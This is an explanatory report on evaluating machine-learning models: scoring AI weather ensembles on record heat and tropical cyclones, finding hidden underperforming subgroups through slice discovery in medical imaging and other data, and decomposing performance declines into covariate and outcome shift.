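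To score the probability of exceeding the threshold, they use the Brier score. This is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. A score with this property is called proper. Scoring only the days with records removes the second half of the left-hand side, so the best choice of p becomes 1.

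Probabilities also serve users with different needs. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, acting is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Someone who can prevent a loss of 20 at a cost of 1 should therefore act on any probability above 5%, but a single forecast of "no record" does not show whether the probability is above that threshold.

The Brier score takes no account of how far the temperature exceeds the threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of temperatures by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. To concentrate on extremes, the evaluator adds up only those above a chosen threshold t, which gives the threshold-weighted CRPS:

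twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, y is the observed temperature, and the bracketed 1 equals one when y ≤ z and zero otherwise. Suppose the old record is 38°C and the forecast gives equal chances to 36°C and 39°C. If the temperature reaches 40°C, the bracketed term is zero from 38 to 40 degrees, while F(z) is 0.5 between 38 and 39 and 1 between 39 and 40, so the score is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. If the temperature reaches only 37°C, the forecast scores 0.25 for the false alarm. A forecast of 36°C with certainty would score 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Because both cases count, forecasts that exaggerate the chance of a record are penalized.

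A good score doesn't guarantee that the stated probabilities are right, so Wessel and colleagues also check tail calibration. The first of its two conditions is that extremes occur as often as the forecasts imply. If a model gives each of 1,000 cases a 2% chance of a record, about 20 records should follow. The occurrence ratio divides the number of extremes that occurred by the number expected, so a ratio above 1 means the model forecasts too few extremes.

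The second condition concerns intensity: when a record falls, the observed temperature should be equally likely to land at any percentile of the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. If it usually lands near the top, the model underestimates how extreme records are. Tail calibration isn't sufficient on its own either, because a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of records every day would meet the first condition without providing any warning.

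### Heat records in 2022

Wessel and colleagues scored land temperature forecasts made up to five days ahead for all of 2022. Weather services usually correct an ensemble statistically before they publish it, so the comparison includes a corrected version of the IFS ensemble. The correction adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread separately for each location. The Brier scores and occurrence ratios below are for forecasts made three days ahead.

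| | IFS ensemble | Corrected IFS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for records, improvement over IFS | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Occurrence ratio for records | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records above every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

(The ranges in the last row cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.)

The last row shows that the physics-based ensemble entirely missed 39% to 45% of heat records, while the two AI ensembles missed 9% to 21%. This miss rate counts only cases where a record was broken, so a forecaster can lower it by forecasting too many records. The corrected IFS has the fewest misses, but its occurrence ratio of 0.72 means it forecast about 39% more records than occurred. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the miss rate isn't a proper score.

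Some misses are also unavoidable. In the earlier example, all 50 members of even a perfect ensemble would fall below the outcome in about 19% of the cases where the outcome is 3. A miss rate of 9% to 21% therefore does not by itself indicate a fault.

The proper scores and the calibration results are better evidence, and they also favour the AI models. The uncorrected IFS ensemble predicted about two records for every three that occurred. The AI ensembles predicted close to the right number, and their forecasts of intensity above the threshold were reliable. On the threshold-weighted CRPS, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS by 22% to 24%, depending on the threshold, and WeatherGen by 16% to 20%. Wessel and colleagues ran 420 tests across models, scores, thresholds and lead times, and all remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

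Much of the gap comes from local errors that a simple correction can remove. WeatherGen's Brier score for records is only about 8% better than that of the corrected IFS, and WeatherNext 2's is about 12% better. A newer correction might narrow the gap further, because Wessel and colleagues fitted theirs to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and ECMWF had since upgraded the IFS several times.

The advantage also varied by region. For records in Asia, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS by more than 30%. In Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, WeatherGen improved on it by only 1% to 2%. Large differences at one location can come from a single event in that year, so the regional figures are less certain than the global ones.

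The London heatwave of 19 July 2022 illustrates the global result. Every member of the IFS ensemble forecast a temperature below the one London reached, both three and a half days ahead and 12 hours ahead. At 12 hours, however, the AI models, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures close to it. A single heatwave can't settle the comparison between the models, especially since this one was chosen because it broke a famous record.

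### Was 2022 new to the models?

These results are a fair test only if the AI models had not trained on the weather of 2022. This condition holds for WeatherGen. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) explain in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that Google produced each year of its forecast archive with a version of the model fine-tuned on data from 2016 up to the start of that year, so the 2022 forecasts come from a model whose training data ended in 2021.

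It is unclear whether WeatherNext 2 was trained on data from 2022, the year Wessel and colleagues chose for their evaluation because forecasts from all the ensembles were available. Alet and colleagues used 2022 as their validation year while developing FGN, then trained the final research model on data through 2022 and tested it on 2023. According to Google, an operational version derived from this research model produced the WeatherNext 2 archive, which begins in January 2022. Neither the archive's description nor Google's published specifications for the model give an end date for the training data, and Wessel and colleagues don't report one either.

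2022 is not a clean test year for WeatherNext 2. If the final research model, or one trained on the same years, made the 2022 forecasts, then it was tested on weather it had trained on. If Google used an earlier version, the weather was new to the network, but the researchers had still chosen the model's design by its performance on 2022. They replaced one of its four component networks because some of that network's forecasts for the year were unstable.

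We can't tell from the scores whether WeatherNext 2 beat WeatherGen in 2022 because it had trained on that year or because it is a better model. Training on 2022 should make its lead unusually large in that year. Its CRPS for land temperature three days ahead was about 10% lower than WeatherGen's. In 2023, which was a clean test, Alet and colleagues measured an average lead of 6.5% over all variables and lead times, and as much as 18% in places, so a 10% lead in 2022 is not clearly unusual.

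The main conclusion should therefore rest on WeatherGen, which also beat the IFS ensemble and its corrected version on records. That result covers only 2022, and its confidence intervals account for variation between days in that year but not between years.

A "record" in this test was also not necessarily new to the model. The thresholds come from 1979 to 2017, while WeatherGen's fine-tuning data run to the end of 2021. If a place broke its 1979–2017 record in 2019 and again in 2022, the second event counts as a record even though the model may have trained on the first. Even if a place had never been that hot before, the model had usually trained on similar heat elsewhere. The test measures forecasts of locally unprecedented heat, which is easier to forecast than weather unlike anything in the training data.

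### Choosing the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so evaluators compare forecasts with a reconstruction. Wessel and colleagues used one called HRES-fc0 for their main results. When they repeated the analysis with ERA5, another reconstruction, many of the records were different. HRES-fc0 has 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Some of the others differ only slightly in date or location.

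The ranking of the models changes with the reference. When scored against ERA5, the two operational AI models lose most of their advantage on extremes, and the IFS ensemble has a better Brier score than they do for records three days ahead. Twelve hours later in the forecast, when it is daytime over most land, the AI models are ahead again. Much of the change comes from mountains, because HRES-fc0 has a finer grid than ERA5. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 learned HRES-fc0's temperature patterns in the mountains, and these count as errors when the reference is ERA5.

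An older version of GenCast, trained on ERA5 without the later fine-tuning, shows the opposite pattern. In forecasts for 2020, it clearly beat the IFS on records when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. A model tends to do best against the data set it was trained on. Wessel and colleagues warn that comparisons against ERA5 probably favor models trained on it, since the IFS scores worse against ERA5.

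Weather stations provide a more independent check. ECMWF uses their measurements in both reconstructions, but neither AI model trained on them directly. Against 5,778 stations, WeatherGen's Brier score for records was 7% better than the IFS's at three days and 16% better at three and a half days. WeatherNext 2's score was 10% and 19% better. These results support the main result, though the margins are smaller.

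All of these models also look less useful for warning people when they are scored against weather stations. The AI ensembles entirely missed 50% to 52% of station records, and the IFS missed 62% to 63%. Some of these misses occur because a grid cell roughly 25 km across can't reproduce every local extreme. For someone who lives near the station, though, a miss rate of about half is more relevant than the 9% to 21% measured on the grid.

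### Tropical cyclones in 2025

Temperature is one of the easier variables to forecast because it varies smoothly over large areas. Cyclones are a harder test because their strongest winds occur in a small region near the centre. Chalumeau and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts for 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, in two periods with different versions of the models. For the 2025 storms, they compared FGN and the operational GenCast with the IFS ensemble.

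To score a track, they turn a storm's positions in the ensemble members into a probability density map, then look up the density where the storm really was. The score is the negative logarithm of that density, averaged over the forecast period, so lower is better. Unlike the distance between the real storm and the average forecast position, this score accounts for cases where the ensemble splits between two possible paths.

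FGN had a better track score than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 qualifying storms, and the operational GenCast did for 78%. Both also placed the regions of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. In the 2021–2023 storms, the version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the IFS for 68% of storms. Comparing the two periods can't show how much fine-tuning helped, because the storms were different and ECMWF had upgraded the IFS in between.

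FGN and GenCast still underestimated the maximum wind compared with HRES-fc0 at short and intermediate lead times, while the average error of the IFS ensemble stayed below 10%. The two models' wind strengths resembled those in ERA5, which is known to underestimate cyclone winds, even though Google had fine-tuned both on HRES-fc0. Their ensembles also had too little spread, which made their forecasts overconfident. Despite these errors, both models learned how wind and pressure are related. The rank correlation between a storm's highest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in HRES-fc0.

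The cyclone study also selects storms by outcome, since it includes only those that eventually reached hurricane strength. A model that produced too many cyclones would therefore not be penalized for the false ones. This affects the comparison of how often ensemble members produced each storm at all, which was 79% for FGN and 66% for the IFS. The track scores are less affected, because exaggerating a storm's strength doesn't obviously help a model predict its position.

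Another restriction may remove some of the hardest cases. A storm qualified for a track score only if all three models produced it in at least ten members at five or more forecast times. Twelve of the 53 storms in 2025 did not qualify, so the 90% figure does not cover them.

Other cyclone comparisons have had different results. Chalumeau and colleagues cite *TCBench* (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026), in which an American physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the AI ensembles tested. *TCBench* used different models, seasons and scoring rules.

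### Which claims still hold

The claim that physics-based models forecast record heat better than AI models came from tests of deterministic models. For ensembles, the evidence from 2022 suggests that AI models do better, subject to the reservation about ERA5. The older finding still matters to anyone who uses a single AI forecast as a heat warning. Even if such a forecast predicts the mean perfectly, it will understate many extremes, so it does not show the worst that could happen.

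Zhang and colleagues also tested wind records, which Wessel and colleagues did not. The weak peak winds that AI models predict in cyclones are a reason not to assume that the heat results apply to wind. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) likewise describes a persistent tendency of AI models to underestimate storm strength and proposes a correction.

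The problem may not affect every version of these models. Chalumeau and colleagues extracted storms from FGN's general weather forecasts, whereas Alet and colleagues mention an experimental extension of FGN that predicts cyclones directly. Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) claims state-of-the-art accuracy for cyclone intensity as well as track, citing a paper in *Nature*. The 2025 results for general forecasts neither confirm nor contradict that claim.

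Sun and colleagues' result also stands, though only for the model they tested. None of the later studies retrained an ensemble with strong storms removed from the training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Repeating the experiment with an ensemble would test those limits more directly than another year of heat records. Another approach is to generate storms that are missing from the historical record. Google released WeatherNext 3 in August 2026 and trained it partly on measurements from weather stations, but none of these four studies tested it.

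## Finding groups nobody has named

An evaluator can measure a group only if somebody has recorded it or thought of it. In medical images, one label such as "fracture" often covers several kinds of case that look different and carry different risks. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They tried three ways of finding these important but unlabeled groups in X-rays. The networks they tested are old now, but evaluators still have the same three approaches to choose from.

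### Three approaches in medical imaging

One approach is schema completion, in which an expert writes a fuller list of subtypes and labels the test set with it. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (those across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of fractures the radiologist classed as subtle. It therefore missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for that group runs from about 76% to 96%.

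The radiologist also labelled subtypes in MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays whose original labels say only "normal" or "abnormal". The model's AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with hardware such as metal implants, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease was the most common of these subtypes, so rarity can't explain its low score. The original labels marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal, so the model was trained on many wrong labels.

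A list of subtypes covers only what its author knows about, and it goes out of date when a new disease or treatment appears. In error auditing, an expert instead looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist did this for a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUROC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain.

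The model had probably learned to recognise the drain, so it did worst on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. A hospital that used it to find new cases would see mostly patients without drains, so the model would do worse than it had in testing. An auditor can miss such a pattern, especially when the group is so rare that only two or three of its cases appear among the errors.

The third approach is clustering. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted all the test images of one class into two to five clusters, using the numbers from the network's last layer before its prediction. They compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster, a difference a radiologist would probably notice. In MURA, the method didn't separate the subtypes. Hardware appeared in 29%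 of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues summarised the gaps across these data sets as reaching 20% on clinically important groups.

### The steps of slice discovery

Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups on which a model makes unusually many errors. It has four steps:

1. Represent each case in a form that a program can search. This can be a row of recorded attributes, such as age and scanner type, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar cases get similar lists.
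2. Search for combinations of attributes, or regions of the embedding, where the model makes many errors.
3. Describe in words what the cases in each region have in common, such as "collapsed lungs without a drain".
4. Collect new cases that fit the description and measure the model's error rate on them.

Many papers stop after the third step, which leaves open whether the described group really is weak.

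### Searching recorded attributes

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, which tests groups such as "men" and then combinations such as "men with doctorates". For each group, it compares the model's average loss inside the group with that on everyone else. It reports the group if the difference is statistically significant and the effect size (the difference relative to the spread of individual losses) is above a threshold. It ranks groups with simpler definitions first, breaking ties by larger group size and then by larger effect size.

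This order makes rare groups easier to miss. In a census data set of 30,000 people, the model's loss was 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates and 0.35 overall, an effect size of 0.33. Slice Finder would not report that group at the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in some experiments. Slice Finder also stops dividing a group after reporting it, so it can report a large group with a mild failure and miss a smaller group within it where the model fails severely.

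Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticised that stopping rule and replaced the ranking with a single score:

score = α(e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α)(n / n_S − 1)

Here e_S is the error rate in the group, e is the overall error rate, n_S is the number of cases in the group and n is the total. The first term raises the score of groups with high error rates, the second lowers the score of small groups, and the evaluator chooses the weight α. A combination can't contain more cases or more errors than any of the groups it combines, so the program can discard whole branches of the search without checking every combination. *SliceLine* finds the highest-scoring groups, whereas Slice Finder can miss them.

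α determines whether a rare group can appear in the results. In the example at the start of this report, the rare group had 2% of cases and a 40% error rate, compared with 3.25% overall. Its error rate is about 12 times the average, but the data set is 50 times its size, so its score is positive only if α is above about 0.81. At α = 0.5, the value listed with the published algorithm, no group can score above zero, because it would need more errors than the whole data set contains. An evaluator looking for rare groups should therefore set α close to 1.

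Both programs can find only groups described by the recorded data. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) extends the approach to images by running SliceLine on metadata such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. Neither program could have found the missing chest drains, because the data had no column for drains.

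### Searching embeddings

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the embedding in the final hidden layer of the model under test. They place a "spotlight" over one region, giving the case at its centre a weight of 1 and cases further away less, down to zero. The program moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss, but the weights must add up to at least a chosen size. Without that limit, it would shrink to the single worst case. To find another group, it reduces the losses it has already covered and searches again.

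For a model that classified faces by sex, the spotlights found faces in profile, young children, and dark-skinned faces in poor light. For a model that rated Amazon reviews, one spotlight found Spanish reviews, which the model consistently classified as negative. The reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, so reading them would have revealed bad labels but probably not the problem with Spanish reviews. The results on chest X-rays were less clear.

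*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings from a separate network, such as CLIP, that places images and text in the same space. It groups cases into clusters whose members have similar embeddings and tend to share the same true label and prediction. A cluster might contain photographs of empty sky that the model labelled "bird". A setting controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embeddings. To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

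The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it searches | What it favours | How small a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder | Combinations of recorded attributes | Simple, large groups above an effect-size threshold | No fixed minimum, but prefers large groups |
| SliceLine | Combinations of recorded attributes | Best trade-off between error rate and size | By default 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger |
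| Spotlight | The tested model's own embedding | Highest average loss in one region | 2% of images, 5% of other data |
| Domino | An embedding shared by images and text | Similar cases with the same kind of error | Tested on groups making up 1% to 10% of a class |

d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlights as small as 0.1% of the data, but couldn't see what the cases in the smallest ones had in common. A group of 50 cases in a test set of 10,000 is therefore below the default size for both SliceLine and Spotlight. The evaluator can lower the minimum, but smaller groups produce more false discoveries and are harder to describe. For a group that rare, an expert's list of subtypes may work better than any search.

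### How often the searches succeed

To measure how often such methods work, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Each setting contained at least one known group on which a model did badly. In some settings the group was rare, in some it had noisy labels, and in others the model relied on a misleading correlation. Domino found 36% of the known groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

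The choice of embedding mattered most for rare groups. On photographs, embeddings from other large pretrained networks gave nearly 15 points higher precision than the tested classifier's own embedding, measured on the ten most typical cases of each discovered group. On chest X-rays, the classifier's own embedding did worst on groups that were rare or had noisy labels, but was competitive where the model relied on a correlation. This makes sense because a classifier that relies on chest drains, for example, must represent them, but it may never have learned the features of a rare group.

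When Domino described rare groups in photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first in only 34.7% of settings and in the top ten in 57.4%. The benchmark assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't measure how well a search finds groups that appear later. More recently, *CB-SLICE* (2026) refined the clustering step by forming groups from human-readable concepts. In its test on sums of handwritten digits, a mixture model like Domino's produced more informative groups than a simpler linear method, with gains of up to about 10 points.

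Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can use the results. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. The researchers then gathered photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector did at least 20 points worse on those photographs than on the object class as a whole.

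| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Across all three sources, about half of the 136 descriptions that Johnson and colleagues could check were correct. A description that fitted most of the photographs was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few, probably because these methods pick out errors. If a detector misses ten trains in snow and finds 200 others in snow, a search may return the ten, and the student will reasonably but wrongly conclude that snow is the problem. Three students described each group, and they did not all agree on three quarters of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

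### When the metadata are missing

Sometimes an evaluator knows which attributes matter, but the hospital where the model runs doesn't record them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as age or image quality from the image itself. The evaluator adjusts the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with real metadata, keeping each patient's images together, and can then compare the model's performance across the predicted groups. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from metadata for 2% to 5% of images.

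On retinal photographs, CAPRA's groups agreed with the true attribute most closely tied to failure in 83.3% of cases, compared with about 37% for two methods that used no metadata. On skin images, the figures were 81.7% and less than 30%. On chest X-rays, however, CAPRA reached only 70.5%, slightly below simple image clusters (72.2%) and well below ExMap (84.2%), a method that clusters maps of which pixels influenced the model.

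CAPRA's estimates of the size of the gaps are less reliable. On the retinal photographs, its groups showed a performance gap of 19.0 points, whereas groups from the real metadata showed 4.9. On the skin images, its groups showed a gap of 10.8 points, whereas the real groups showed 33.4. Wrong predictions can shrink a gap by mixing the groups, or enlarge it, for example if poor images cause errors in both the attribute predictor and the diagnostic model. CAPRA can help identify which attribute to investigate, but measuring the gap still requires real metadata. Li and colleagues warn against treating the predicted attributes as the truth.

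CAPRA also can't find an attribute that isn't on its list. If a new camera comes into use, the adjustment made on older images may no longer be valid, so the evaluator needs a fresh sample of metadata.

### What an embedding may leave out

During training, a network learns to ignore differences that don't affect the label, such as slight blur or sensor noise. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that the network's embedding may therefore hide differences in image acquisition that cause some failures. They suggest searching the raw signal instead of the embedding.

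The method uses a Fourier transform to break each image down into patterns, from coarse shapes to fine detail. For each level of detail, it averages the strength of the patterns in all directions, which gives one curve per image. It then groups images whose curves have similar shapes, regardless of overall brightness. The grouping doesn't use the labels or the model's errors.

They trained classifiers on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on three other collections. In one of these, for detecting fluid around the lungs, grouping by age, sex and viewing angle gave AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.863, while the worst spectral group scored 0.645. That score matches their outlier group's, which pools all clusters with fewer than ten images. Those images may be unusual in quite different ways, so the low score is a warning about odd images, but an evaluator couldn't describe them as a group.

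To test whether chance could explain their results, Halimi and colleagues compared spectral clusters with random clusters of the same sizes and label proportions. AUROC consistently varied more between the spectral clusters, sometimes nearly twice as much. But they ran this check on images pooled from four collections, so some of the variation could arise because the curves differ between collections. The outlier groups also scored higher than average in two of nine comparisons. They did not directly test their method against Domino or Spotlight, so the argument that embeddings miss these failures is plausible but unproven. An evaluator who knows that a hospital has replaced its scanners has good reason to try both kinds of search.

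### The worst of 1,000 random groups

A search can also turn up groups that look weak only by chance, as the worst of 40 equally good groups did in the earlier example. Suppose the true error rate is again 10% everywhere, and the evaluator examines 1,000 random groups of 50 cases each. The chance that a given group has 13 or more errors is only about 0.1%, but among 1,000 groups we should expect about one such group. If the groups are independent, the worst group's error rate will average about 26%, with a 96% chance of being at least 24%.

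Real searches examine far more than 1,000 groups. With 20 attributes of five values each, there are 100 groups defined by one attribute, 4,750 defined by two and 142,500 defined by three. Many of these groups overlap, so there are fewer independent chances to be wrong than there are groups, but there are still many.

False discoveries remain a risk with SliceLine, although Sagadeeva and Boehm consider them unlikely because it has a minimum group size and people inspect its top results. In a test set of 5,000 cases, the default minimum is 50, the same size as the groups in this example. Inspection doesn't solve the problem either, since the students in the user study often gave convincing descriptions that were wrong.

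Slice Finder does control false discoveries, with a procedure called alpha-investing. It starts with a small budget of allowed false alarms, uses some of it on each test, and gains more with each discovery. Unlike the corrections for multiple comparisons described earlier, this procedure doesn't require the evaluator to know the number of tests in advance. But Slice Finder tests large groups before small ones and uses its budget aggressively, so there may be little left when it reaches the rare groups.

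### Confirming a group on new cases

A simpler safeguard is to keep some test cases out of the search. The evaluator finds a suspicious group in the remaining cases, then measures its error rate on the held-out cases without changing the group's definition. For the false group with a 26% error rate, the expected rate on the held-out cases is 10% again.

Suppose the evaluator decides in advance to confirm a group only if the model gets at least ten of 50 new cases wrong. A false group with a true error rate of 10% will meet that threshold about 2.5% of the time. A group with a true rate of 26% will meet it 87% of the time, but one with a true rate of 20% will do so only 56% of the time, so missing the threshold doesn't prove that a group is fine. If the evaluator checks several groups, the correction for multiple comparisons has to cover only those groups, not the thousands in the original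 search.

The evaluator should test the description as well as the region. If the description is "trains in snow", the new sample must include every available train in snow, or a random selection of them, and not only those closest to the original errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to label data for any group a user describes. This makes it easier to gather the cases, though someone should check a sample of the labels. Whoever assigns cases to the group should not see the model's answers, because knowing which cases it got wrong can influence borderline decisions. In medical data, no patient should appear in both the original data and the new sample, because errors on the same patient tend to recur.

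Ideally the confirmation cases come from a later period. A developer might train on records up to 2022, search for weak groups in 2023 and confirm them in 2024. This shows whether a weakness lasts, and rules out groups that existed only because, say, a scanner was faulty for a month. It can't confirm groups that first appear in 2024, so the evaluator should repeat the search as new data arrive.

With only a later set, an evaluator who sees the group's error rate return to normal in 2024 can't tell whether the original finding was chance or the group has changed. The evaluator can separate these explanations by also holding back a random part of the 2023 cases. If the model does poorly on the group in those cases but not in 2024, the weakness was probably real and has since gone away. With a rare group, dividing the cases three ways may leave too few in each part. The evaluator should then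 report the group as suspected, with the number of cases and errors in each part, and collect more cases before anyone acts on the finding.

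## Explaining why a group got worse

After confirming that a model's error rate on a group has risen, developers need to know why before they can choose a fix. One possible cause is covariate shift, where the group now contains more of the cases that were always hard. The old training data may then still be good enough to train a better model. Another possible cause is outcome shift, where the same kinds of case now lead to different outcomes, so more of the old data won't help.

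### Splitting the change in two

Suppose a group consists of several kinds of case. Kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the group in the old period and pᵢ′ in the new one, and the model's error rates on it are eᵢ and eᵢ′. The group's error rate is the sum of share times error, so it goes from Σpᵢeᵢ to Σpᵢ′eᵢ′. To separate the causes, we add an intermediate step, Σpᵢ′eᵢ, which is the error rate the group would have with its new mix of cases and the old error rates. The change then splits into two parts:

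change in error = Σ(pᵢ′ − pᵢ)eᵢ + Σpᵢ′(eᵢ′ − eᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of covariate shift, and the second is the effect of outcome shift. Without retraining, a model makes the same prediction for the same input, so its error rate on that input can change only if the outcomes for that input change.

| Kind of patient | Share before | Error before | Share after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
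| Low-risk | 80% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| High-risk | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Whole group | 100% | 10% | 100% | 22.5% |

With the new shares and the old errors, the group's error rate would be 17.5%. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 7.5 points of the rise and outcome shift for the other 5.

The order of the steps affects the result. If we change the error rates first and the shares second, outcome shift accounts for only 2 points and covariate shift for 10.5. The 3-point difference between the two orders is the extra share of high-risk patients (30% of the group) multiplied by the extra error on each of them (10 points). It arises only when both the shares and the error rates change, and the second step always includes it. Singh and colleagues change the mix of cases first. An evaluator can use either order but should use the same one when comparing groups or years.

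The split also depends on what the hospital records. Suppose a quarter of the high-risk patients have had an earlier operation that nobody entered in the data, and the model is wrong about 60% of them and 20% of the others. Its error rate on high-risk patients is then 30%. If the share with an earlier operation rises to a half, the error rate becomes 40%, although nothing has changed for either kind of patient. The evaluator attributes 5 points of the 12.5-point rise to outcome shift, but would attribute the whole rise to covariate shift if the hospital recorded earlier operations.

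### Cases that occur in only one period

The intermediate step needs an old error rate for every kind of case in the new period, but a kind that has only just appeared doesn't have one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring outcome shift only on a "shared" mix of cases that are reasonably common in both data sets. Each kind's weight in this mix is proportional to pᵢpᵢ′/(pᵢ + pᵢ′), which is zero if the kind is missing from either data set.

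Suppose a third kind of patient appears in the new period and makes up 20% of the group, with an error rate of 50%. The other two kinds make up 40% each and have the same error rates as before.

| Step | Low-risk | High-risk | New kind | Errors used | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old period | 80% | 20% | 0% | Old | 10.0% |
| Shared mix | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | Old | 13.3% |
| Shared mix | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | New | 16.7% |
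| New period | 40% | 40% | 20% | New | 28.0% |

The first step (3.3 points) is covariate shift towards cases the model already found hard. The second (also 3.3 points) is outcome shift. The last (11.3 points) is covariate shift towards cases that were rare or missing in the old data. Without the new kind, the new period would be the same as the 50/50 group from the first example, with an error rate of 22.5%. The new kind therefore adds 5.5 points, and the other 5.8 come from further growth in the number of high-risk patients. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two covariate terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

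Real records have too many variables to list every kind of case. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict which data set a record comes from. If the two data sets are the same size, each old case gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it is new, and each new case gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it is old. Cases that the classifier can confidently assign to one data set get weights near zero, because they have no counterparts in the other.

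Cai and colleagues tried this on the satellite images discussed earlier, using the features in the last layer before the network's prediction. With ordinary training, most of the lost accuracy came from covariate shift, a change in the mix of features. They also tested DANN, which trains the network to produce features that look alike in the two periods. DANN reduced the loss from covariate shift, but the loss from outcome shift grew, and accuracy on the later images did not improve. They analysed all regions together, so their result doesn't explain the collapse in Africa.

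### How SHIFT searches for an affected group

These calculations require the evaluator to specify a group first. Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, combines the decomposition with a search for groups the evaluator has not specified. It looks for covariate shift and outcome shift separately because they may harm different people.

An expert first sets a minimum group size, ε, and a tolerance, τ, for the largest acceptable decline. SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses:

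- In every group that makes up at least ε of both data sets, covariate shift has raised the error rate by no more than τ.
- In every such group, outcome shift has raised the error rate by no more than τ.

Rejecting a hypothesis means that at least one group has got worse by more than the tolerance for the reason being tested. There are too many possible groups to test each one, so SHIFT divides the data into two parts. It uses the first part to train models that estimate each case's expected error under old and new conditions. The candidate group for outcome shift consists of the cases whose estimated error has risen by more than τ. (The search for covariate shift is more complicated, because it depends on how the group's make-up differs between the two data sets.) SHIFT then tests only the candidate group on the second part, correcting for mistakes in the estimated errors. As with slice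 discovery, testing on separate cases prevents the search from inflating the result. However, SHIFT can miss a real decline if it picks a poor candidate.

If SHIFT rejects either hypothesis, a second stage looks for the variables responsible. For covariate shift, the test assumes that only the chosen variables changed in frequency and that the others kept their old relationship to them. For outcome shift, it assumes that the new outcome depends only on the patient's old risk and the chosen variables. In both cases, the null hypothesis is that this simpler change explains the decline to within τ in every group of at least the minimum size.

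SHIFT flags a variable when it *fails* to reject that hypothesis, so a flag means only that the data don't contradict the explanation. With few cases, the test can rule out little, and SHIFT may flag many variables unrelated to the decline. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable for users who don't want to overlook a possible fix, and they leave an expert to find the true cause among the flagged variables.

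### Simulations and case studies

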